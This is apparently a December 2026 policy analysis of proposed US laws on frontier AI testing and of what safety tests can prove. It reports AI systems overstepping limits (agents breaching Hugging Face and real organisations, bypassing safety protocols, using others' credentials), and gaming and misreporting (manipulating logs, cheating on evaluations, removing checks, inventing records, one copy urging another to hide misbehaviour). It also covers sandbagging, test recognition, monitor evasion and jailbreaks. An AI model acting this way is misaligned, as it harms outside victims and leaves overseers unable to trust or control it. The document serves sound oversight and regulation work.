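The proposals differ even more over which harms count. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have given help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Twenty separate break-ins that each cost $100 million would cause $2 billion in damage but fall outside the definition unless officials treated them as one incident.

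The bill sensibly does not count information towards the risk if people can already find it from a source other than an AI model of the same general kind. A developer therefore could not excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's model gives it too. This seems to avoid the moving baseline that weakens OpenAI's marginal-risk test for open weights.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers much more, including scheming by an AI system and damage to civil liberties, competition and labour markets. Its definition of loss of control includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which every current model sometimes does in trivial ways, so testers would have to decide which failures matter. The executive order covers only cyber abilities. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, adds chemical, biological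 and radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A model could pass both reviews and still be hard to control.

### Testing abilities and safeguards

Because nobody can test directly whether a model will contribute to 50 deaths, testers list the abilities that such a harm would require and set tasks for each. An attack on a power company, for example, requires finding a flaw, exploiting it and moving through the network unnoticed. UK AISI uses 70 short cyber tasks to test single skills of this kind and a 32-step simulated attack to test whether a model can combine them. For loss of control, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department report on self-replication, scheming, autonomous decisions and the automation of AI research.

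Keeping test tasks secret stops developers from training a model to pass them and avoids giving attackers a list of useful skills. But outsiders can't check whether secret tasks measure what they are meant to. A law could require the abilities being tested and a few retired tasks to be published, while keeping the current tasks secret.

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or no suitable software. Elicitation means removing those other causes. Testers also need a version of the model without refusals, since a refusal hides what the model could have done. The number of attempts matters as well, because an attacker can simply try again. If a model succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, then over n tries:

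chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 41% chance of solving the task within five attempts and a 99.5% chance within 50. A company that chooses the number of attempts can therefore largely determine its result. One of UK AISI's long tests cost $85 per attempt with a Claude Opus model. At that price, 50 attempts would cost about $4,250, so cost is rarely a good reason to stop at five.

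Separate tests of safeguards measure how hard it is to get dangerous help from the product that customers will use. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require testing methods at least as strong as the jailbreaks expected in the real world, and red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) with the skills of sophisticated attackers. This standard is demanding, but it doesn't specify how long the red team should keep trying. Amazon's researchers got round some of Fable 5's safeguards after other testers had already spent thousands of hours on them.

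### Who tests, and what they may see

A company knows its model best and can test it at any time, but it loses money if the model fails a test. Government testers don't have that conflict of interest, and they can use classified knowledge of weapons and foreign attackers. Gottheimer argues that outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

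A government agency can also make mistakes that nobody corrects. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the executive order has the NSA both set the standard and judge models against it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models instead, because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and the extra step would take some time.

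The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers that a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license. A verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. It could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Nobody could sue a verifier over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct.

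The weak point is that each developer would hire its own verifier. If six companies qualify and a verifier works for two of them, a dispute with one could cost it half its income. The bill requires Congress's audit office to report every year on the verifiers' independence, but that may be too late to change a particular assessment. Most of the pressure to please clients would go away if a regulator assigned verifiers to companies and collected the fees itself.

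Testers' access can range from a customer's account to the company's own files and staff. With only a customer's account, testers can examine a model's safeguards but may badly underestimate what it could do without them. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Secretary demand the code, training data and weights. Under FRONTIER, verifiers could see unredacted records, speak to staff and examine systems, and their reports would have to describe any limits on that access.

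Dario Amodei went further in September 2026, promising a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, with desks, badges and company laptops, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly made the same commitment. Evaluators inside a company can see how its staff use unreleased models, which they can't learn from testing a finished product. But a company can end a voluntary arrangement when the evaluators become inconvenient, so a statute would have to protect their access and their freedom to report.

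Developers can withdraw voluntary access, as UK AISI found that month. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first, although American testers had access. It was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of its pre-release tests. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model.

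Three weeks later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites unnamed sources who told Politico that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. The companies did not reply to ITPro's request for confirmation.

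The exclusion was not complete, since UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. If the official's description is right, British testers must wait their turn and may not get access before launch. Without their tests, there would be no second opinion on models whose American test results are secret. Britain could require access by law before a model is sold there, but a company might then choose not to sell the model in Britain, and the American government might still object.

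### Deadlines and publication

The executive order allows up to 30 days for a review, and the American AI Security Act would allow 30 days plus one 30-day extension. Officials could meet these deadlines only if they had enough staff. Anthropic and OpenAI launched at least four models between them in September 2026. If the government had to review 36 new models and major updates a year, and a team spent 30 days on each, one team could complete about 12. The government would therefore need three teams, or six if every review took 60 days. With only two teams and 30-day reviews, about 12 of the 36 would go unreviewed that year.

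Under Gottheimer's bill, the developer could release those 12 anyway, because the bill permits deployment if the government misses its deadline. The same rule weakens the proposal for mandatory CAISI evaluations that the Institute for Security and Technology examined. Drafters can reduce this problem by funding the testers before the testing requirement takes effect and by letting them test the most capable models first.

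Staffing is also a concern for the FRONTIER Act. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists what the new office would have to do, including licensing verifiers, reviewing incident reports and defining which changes to a model are substantial. The bill gives the office 180 days to write three sets of rules, and much of this work cannot start until they are written.

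Drafters must also decide what to disclose to the public. Neither the administration nor the companies are required to release the results of reviews under the executive order or disclose who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each assessment within 30 days. Officials would have access to the full report and could challenge excessive redactions.

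Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a model's skill with pathogens could help an attacker choose which model to use. But a regulator can safely publish who tested the model, for which dangers, what access the testers had, and whether the model met the standard. Outsiders could then at least see whether the government treated two companies alike, which was impossible during the Fable 5 dispute.

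### What happens after a bad result

How strict a testing law is depends on what happens when a model fails. Two laws could require the same tests, but one might only require the developer to warn users about a failure, while the other bans the model's release.

| Consequence | What the developer may do | Who can stop the model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Release the model after disclosing the risk | Nobody, on the strength of the test alone | California's SB 53 |
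| Duty to fix | Release it after making the required changes | The tester or agency that judges the repair | American AI Security Act |
| Court order | Continue until a judge forbids it | A government lawyer, then a judge | Injunctions under the FRONTIER Act |
| Official's order | Continue until an official forbids it, then appeal | One senior official | Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act |

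Publishing test results relies on customers, investors and journalists to put pressure on the company. It leaves the government little room to abuse its power. But most victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic would not be the developer's customers, and a report that a model is exceptionally good at hacking might attract some buyers.

A duty to fix faults works well when a fix is available. For example, Anthropic trained a new classifier against the Fable 5 jailbreak in less than three weeks. But the duty is a poor remedy for a model that deceives its testers, because retraining may only teach the model to hide the deception better. The law then needs a fallback, such as a ban on release until testers find convincing evidence that the deception has stopped.

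The FRONTIER Act stops somewhat short of requiring developers to fix problems. The verifier recommends corrective actions, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The penalties clearly apply to a developer that fails to respond, but it is less clear whether they apply to one that responds and then does too little. The Attorney General can ask a court to enforce compliance with the assessment rules, but a judge would first have to decide what those rules require.

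An official's order is faster. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model with a provisional order for up to 45 days, then with a final order for up to 90. Stopping it for longer than those 135 days would require a new finding. The Secretary would have to give reasons for each order and set out the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had none of these protections.

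The bill would also make this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department might still be able to send another such letter by arguing that it was acting on different grounds, such as the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the model.

Fines need to grow with the company. A developer at the bill's top threshold, with revenue of $5 billion over three years, takes in about $4.6 million a day. The maximum fine for an ordinary violation, $1 million a day, is 22% of that. For a company with ten times the revenue, it is about 2%, which may be cheaper than delaying a product. The penalty for defying an emergency order is up to $10 million a day. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill makes $1 million a day the minimum instead of the maximum, so courts could fine larger companies more if they were willing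 to.

Mandatory testing combined with a power to block release is close to a licence. It has both parts of what Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation, even if the statute never mentions permission. The American AI Security Act comes closest to this among the current bills. A developer would have to submit its model before release, wait up to 60 days and generally adopt the NSA's recommendations. The main differences from a licence are that the developer could release the model if the NSA missed the deadline, and would not need approval to train it.

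The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would bar developers from deploying a covered system unless they took part in its testing programme, but the system would not have to pass the tests. A developer that supplied all the requested materials could release a model the day after receiving an alarming report on it. However, the bill sets no time limit for the tests and requires developers to supply materials on request. Officials could therefore hold up a release by asking for more, which would amount to a veto. A drafter who wants officials to be able to block releases should say so in the bill and set a standard and a deadline for their decisions.

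### The schemes in early December 2026

| Scheme | Who tests | After a bad result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 and its August framework | The government, if the developer agrees | The order sets no consequence; the framework is secret | In use |
| White House accord | Company teams and outside auditors | Review by a board committee; no legal penalty | First deadlines at the end of December and January |
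| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department | A report, with no pass mark | In a Senate committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers, for the largest companies | Corrective advice; an emergency order if catastrophe is imminent | In House committees; a revision is under way |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Release generally depends on adopting its recommendations | In House committees |
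| EU AI Act | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses | The Commission can seek repairs or withdrawal, and fine companies | In force |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Publication | In force |

The administration finished the framework for voluntary testing by its 1 August deadline. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). OpenAI nonetheless submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and Altman called the process "productive". The scheme builds on older arrangements, such as Google and Microsoft's agreement in May to give the government access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

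CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers are broader than the executive order because they cover biological and chemical dangers as well as cyber abilities. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects CAISI to contribute to the new reviews. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says that the final order, unlike the May draft, gave the Commerce Secretary a place in the consultations. That change seems to make CAISI's involvement more likely. Davis Wright Tremaine also warns that the government could use its early access to win concessions from developers, and that a classified threshold lets it widen the reviews without public notice.

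On 3 December, the six signatories of the September accord agreed to its first deadlines. They are to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors may therefore start a month before the minimum standards are settled. The companies plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for auditing standards, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. If the industry writes those standards alone, the audits will mainly show that companies follow their own rules.

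None of the American bills in the table has reached a floor vote, and all will lapse in January unless their sponsors reintroduce them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI legislation could not be rushed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The FRONTIER Act is before two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting it, so far without the agreement of her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, according to Lau and colleagues, and so would cover some internal work. Parts of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill may also survive in a larger draft from the Office of Sen. Blackburn, which contains a title with matching headings on compulsory participation and an evaluation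 programme.

The main obstacle to agreement is whether federal law should override state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Its sponsors aimed this clause at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. Trahan's revision would displace only weaker state laws, but by late November she had published only a summary, not the bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast. Representative Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, also opposes a federal limit on how strict state laws can be and is drafting his own testing bill. A weak federal law that replaced stronger state ones could leave the public with less protection than it has now.

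The EU's AI Act already gives the Commission the kind of power that American bills only propose. The Commission can evaluate a model with systemic risk itself and ask the company to repair, restrict or withdraw it. If the company does not comply, it faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore block a model, but developers do not need its approval before release, as they would under a licence.

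### When the tests must happen

The break-ins of 2026 happened while companies were testing their own models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation in July. A letter from ten House members, described in ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*, cites an independent review which found that hundreds of agents had organised themselves, bypassed safety protocols and manipulated logs. According to the letter, OpenAI did not notice for a week, even though it was running the evaluation. Senator Sanders's office gives a longer delay.

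Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In both cases the harm came before release, so a law that first required tests at release would have applied too late to prevent it.

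Running the same tests earlier would not have solved the problem either, because the harm began during the tests. Good elicitation means giving a model powerful tools and pressing it to do its best at something dangerous. A law that requires more thorough testing therefore leads to more of the activity that went wrong, so it also has to regulate how companies test. Before a dangerous test starts, someone outside the project should confirm that the model cannot reach real networks. Monitoring should run on systems the model cannot alter, and staff should be able to stop everything at once. Testers could also begin with a few agents and limited tools, and add more only while the containment holds.

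Testing is first useful during training. Tests of a partly trained model can show how quickly its hacking skills are growing, so the company can strengthen its containment before it tests the finished version. The model should be tested again before the company gives it to its own staff or lets it work unattended on internal systems, because a test at release comes too late to protect against loss of control during internal use. A test just before release is still necessary to assess the risk of misuse, because the final safeguards exist by then and attackers are about to get access.

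The SAFE AI Act is one of the few current proposals that require tests before internal use. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill applies to developers as soon as they take steps to start a covered training run, so officials could ask for information early. However, its ban on deployment covers only systems that leave the developer's custody. The reviews in Gottheimer's proposal take place before initial release and after substantial modifications.

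The FRONTIER Act's provisions on safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency orders cover internal use of models. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach as a loss of control, because that part of the bill's definition makes no exception for testing. But the Secretary could have issued an emergency order only after finding that the model threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion in property. Drafters could add a lower threshold for temporarily halting one dangerous experiment, since that costs a company far less than suspending a product.

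The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident, with an exception for structured testing. The exception makes sense when a model behaves badly inside a sealed test, because the test is meant to find such behaviour. It should end as soon as the model affects anything outside the test.

Testing also has to continue after release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier must report at least every six months, and within seven days if a new ability or a change to the model invalidates its earlier conclusions. Officials can order an extra assessment after an incident or a substantial modification, such as a new fine-tuning option or the release of weights. Reporting every six months would not be enough on its own, since Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 only twelve weeks after Mythos 5.

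Developers update their products too often for a full test each time. A practical rule would require a short automated test for every update, and a full test if the score rose by more than a set margin. Publishing the weights, or giving the model new tools that let it act on other computers, should require a full test whatever the score, because these steps can change the danger even when the model stays the same.

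## What a passed safety test shows

A testing law depends on what officials can conclude from a result. If a model breaks into a simulated network, testers know that it can. If it doesn't break in, it may lack the ability, the testers may have failed to elicit it, or the model may have been unlucky. Tests can therefore prove that a dangerous ability is present much more easily than they can prove it is absent, but a regulator deciding whether a model is safe to release mostly needs proof of absence.

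### How much a run of failures rules out

A model that succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt will fail all n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers who see no success can work out the highest p that would still produce such a run of failures 5% of the time:

highest plausible success rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A model that fails a test task in all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%, if we accept the conventional 5% risk of being misled. Even a model that succeeds one time in four could fail ten times in a row by chance. If a regulator accepted only a 1% risk, ten failures would leave open a success rate of up to 37%.

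| Attempts, all failures | Highest plausible success rate | Chance that a model with a true rate of 30% fails every time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 34% |
| 5 | 45% | 17% |
| 10 | 26% | 3% |
| 50 | 6% | Practically zero |
| 300 | 1% | Practically zero |

A model may pass a safety test only because testers gave it too few attempts. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish UK AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. If the true success rate was 30%, testers who stopped after three attempts would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing no complete attack. Even with ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 7% and 65%. Partial results help because Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and a regulator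 who saw that figure would know the model was close even if it had never finished.

Rare behaviour is harder to catch. In July 2026 UK AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. At that rate, about 8%, ten runs would miss the behaviour 43% of the time. The rate probably differed between models, so the behaviour may have been even easier to miss in some of them.

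A fault that appears once in 10,000 tasks would appear 100 times a day in a model that handles a million tasks daily. To rule out a fault at that rate, testers would need about 30,000 runs without seeing it. At $85 a run, the price of one of UK AISI's long tests with a Claude Opus model, those runs would cost about $2.5 million. A frontier developer could afford this, but someone would also have to check 30,000 records within the time allowed for the review.

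More attempts reduce only the effect of luck. If the testers' instructions are bad, 300 attempts can all fail for the same reason, and the formula will still give a reassuring 1%.

### The trial in a biology laboratory

A model can attack a simulated network by itself, but for biological weapons the main concern is how much it helps a person. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of such help in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

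Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a real effect, so this result does not show that the models didn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have detected it only about 36% of the time.

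In an analysis they added afterwards, they pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. More people completed the intermediate steps with AI than without it on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

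The trial cannot show how much today's models would help. It ran from June to August 2025, mostly with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. The participants also got less out of the models than a skilled user might have. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

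The trial suggests that written tests can exaggerate danger. The models had done well on written biology tests, some better than experts, yet they gave novices at most modest help in the laboratory. A regulator who blocked models on written scores alone might stop some that add little to the risk. But laboratory trials are too slow for a 30-day review. This one took eight weeks, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Governments could instead run such trials every year or so to find out which quicker tests predict real help.

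### Time limits and artificial tasks

Weak elicitation is the simplest way for a test to miss an ability. For one set of short cyber tasks, UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens each so that it can compare results over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that this limit understates what frontier models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. A regulator who saw only the capped result would have underestimated the model, since a serious attacker need not keep to the limit.

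The institute allowed 100 million tokens for the network attack, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. No token budget can therefore show the most a model could do. A law can at least require testers to report how results rise with the budget, so that officials can see whether the results have levelled off.

Tasks can also differ from real attacks in ways that make a model look more dangerous. UK AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model starts with access to the network. The institute therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems, and says it can't be sure about well-defended ones.

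A model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the skill the test is named after. Mythos Preview at first failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which is about attacking industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office network before its industrial skills could make a difference. A newer version of the same model completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and the 32-step attack in 6 of 10, up from three. The improvement on the 32-step attack could be luck, but the first completion of "Cooling Tower" is harder to dismiss, so one version's failure to complete an attack is weak evidence that the next version will also fail.

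Tests of safeguards can be artificial too. A model may refuse a dangerous request when a tester makes it once, but help a user who works up to it over a long conversation. Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may miss this, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Groups of agents are even harder to test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are more sources of variation when a model is given tools, and more again when several agents are involved. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked as a group, so testing one agent alone might not have predicted what they did.

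### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only during tests, or deliberately underperform to hide an ability, which is called sandbagging. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell the difference. They showed each model records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect recognition 100%. The models scored between 76% and 89%. Among each company's closed models, the newest scored highest.

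These scores measure how well models can recognise a test when asked, not how often they notice one unprompted. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper bound, assuming the models answered honestly. The real-use records also came from public sources and may not resemble any company's traffic.

Other evidence suggests that models notice tests without being asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones in all of them, with scores above 70% on the same kind of scale. OpenAI found more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to its safety report as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Chinese models also recognise tests. The Singaporean laboratory Neo Research gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% on its own measure, according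 to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what a model does. In some earlier experiments reviewed by Li and colleagues, altering the internal activity linked to recognising tests also changed the models' safety-related behaviour. But models do not always behave better in tests than in real use. In November 2026 two OpenAI researchers compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real cases from the company's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

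The models' written reasoning suggests why. They mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases, against 5% to 23% of the real ones, but often misjudged the test's purpose. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should respect the warning, but only 23% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. The study covered only six models and matched test cases to real ones roughly, but it shows that recognising a test can make a model look less safe than it is, as well as safer.

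For a regulator, sandbagging is the more worrying possibility. Anthropic's 2026 risk report says that a model might deliberately underperform on a dangerous task to improve its chances of release or to be monitored less, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. This strategy has not been observed. The report also says that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to pursue very long-term goals.

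*Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not fully complete its review of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model's ability to recognise tests made the results too hard to interpret. A law that required only a finished report would give Apollo a reason to publish a weak conclusion. The law should let testers report that they could not reach a conclusion, and treat that as a failure to show safety.

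More realistic tests help only partly. UK AISI rebuilt its test environment so that models could no longer reliably tell an ordinary task inside it from real use. When asked, the models could still identify the safety tests, because the tasks themselves revealed their purpose. A scenario that gives a model a chance to sabotage safety research is unusual even if its files look realistic.

### Cheating and the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

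A model can also get a good result without doing the task, for example by looking up the answer or breaking into the software that marks its work. UK AISI found that all five models it checked for this in its cyber tests sometimes tried it. The rates ran from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When a configuration mistake made a task impossible, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems.

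Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable check. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. AISI has people review the records of every test it publishes, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has affected the results. It says this review takes time and that fast releases make it harder.

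A model that cheats on a test can leave testers without a usable number. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software, and the result depended on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

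| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what its tasks can reliably measure |

None of the three counts is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting such runs as failures can understate its ability. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the evidence about several informative long tasks, which is why the middle range is so wide. METR considers none of the figures robust.

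METR had this problem even though OpenAI had given it a version of the model without the usual restrictions and let it read the model's unedited reasoning. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. Under a statutory limit of 24 hours, the model would have passed by the usual method and failed by the other two. A law that relies on a single number therefore has to state in advance how testers will count cheating.

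### Tests that models outgrow

A test stops being informative when models get nearly everything right. Before April 2025, no model could complete UK AISI's expert-level cyber tasks. A year later, Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time. It also succeeded every time on the longest tasks in the set that UK AISI uses to track time horizons, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. The longest task takes a human expert about 12 hours, so the set can't show whether the model would manage one that takes 50 or 100 hours.

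A regulator can still use a test on which models get full marks. If the law requires strong safeguards before the release of any model that can do 12-hour attacks, full marks on a test that includes such attacks show that the model needs them. But if the legal limit is above the hardest task, a model well below the limit and one well above it can get the same score. Before relying on a limit, drafters should require testers to have tasks that are harder than it.

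Harder tasks take longer to build and check. UK AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more in this set, and few human completion times to compare with the models'. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a task set that will still be hard enough in a year needs some tasks nearly six times as long as those today's best model can complete. Two later models exceeded that trend, so even tasks that long might not be enough.

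### Ways to make a pass more reliable

Evaluators accept most of these criticisms but still think testing is useful. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, told NPR that test results remain among the best evidence about the safety of AI models. Without them, a regulator would have to rely on the developer's word or on training compute, which is weaker evidence about a particular model.

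A law can allow for chance by requiring the highest plausible success rate to be below a limit. If a model passed whenever testers saw no success, a developer would gain by running few attempts. With a limit, the developer has a reason to pay for more, because even a harmless model would fail if tested too few times. Testers would need 59 attempts without a success to show a rate below 5%, and 299 to show a rate below 1%. The same approach works for other measurements. If the top of METR's range had to be below 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed on all three counts.

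A safety margin covers errors that are not due to chance. If testers think that better tools could double the length of task a model can complete, a law meant to stop models that can complete 24-hour tasks should apply from 12 hours. The margin would also stop more models that are harmless. Nobody knows how large it should be for sandbagging, because a model that hides an ability could hide almost all of it. Margins therefore work best for weak elicitation, where testers can estimate the error by testing with more time and better tools.

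Deeper access helps with the rest. Researchers who can examine a model's internal activity may find signs that it recognises a test, even when its answers don't show this. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable each test is alongside its results, so that officials can give less weight to tests that models easily spot. Evaluators also need to see what happens inside the company. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which one copy of the model had tried to get another to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR could hardly have discovered these incidents by itself.

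METR found it reassuring that the model's faults were so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. METR would worry more if the next model showed far fewer faults, since training might have taught it to hide them. METR says an ordinary test before release can't settle whether a model is hiding faults, and that finding out takes deep access to the company's internal systems.

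Testers can learn little from access to a model if they don't have enough time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed on five working days of access to OpenAI's Astra but got four, according to NPR. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days. SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its work, so it could rule out less in its report. A statute could set a minimum testing period and pause it whenever the testers lose access.

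Monitoring after release can catch what tests miss, because it covers far more runs, on real tasks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which other AI agents with large computing budgets search for faults. According to Infobae, the audits found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and invented records without telling the user. But monitoring can fail for the same reasons as testing. According to its safety report, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

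Developers can combine this evidence in a safety case. They make a specific claim, for example that the model cannot complete an attack on a company network without expert help, or that its safeguards would stop anyone who tried. They then give the evidence for each step of their argument and say what would prove the claim wrong. Reviewers can challenge the weakest step, which is harder to do with a long list of scores.

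Anthropic says it keeps parallel lines of argument so that its conclusions don't depend on behaviour tests alone, according to Business Standard. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But if one depends on a test of hacking skill, the other depends on a test of honesty, and the model recognises both tests, the arguments may both be wrong for the same reason. The chance that both are wrong could then be close to 10%. A reviewer should therefore check what the arguments have in common before treating them as independent.

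### Correcting a mistake after release

Suppose a model passes its tests, and three months later a researcher finds a way to get dangerous help from it. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can repair or withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The missed flaw endangers people only until someone notices it and the developer responds.

If the developer has published the weights, other people's copies stay as they were, and their owners can use the researcher's method on them. They can also give the model better tools and let it work for longer as computing gets cheaper. A test of an open-weight model would therefore have to predict the best performance anyone could get from it for as long as people keep copies, whereas a test of a hosted model has to hold only until the next test.

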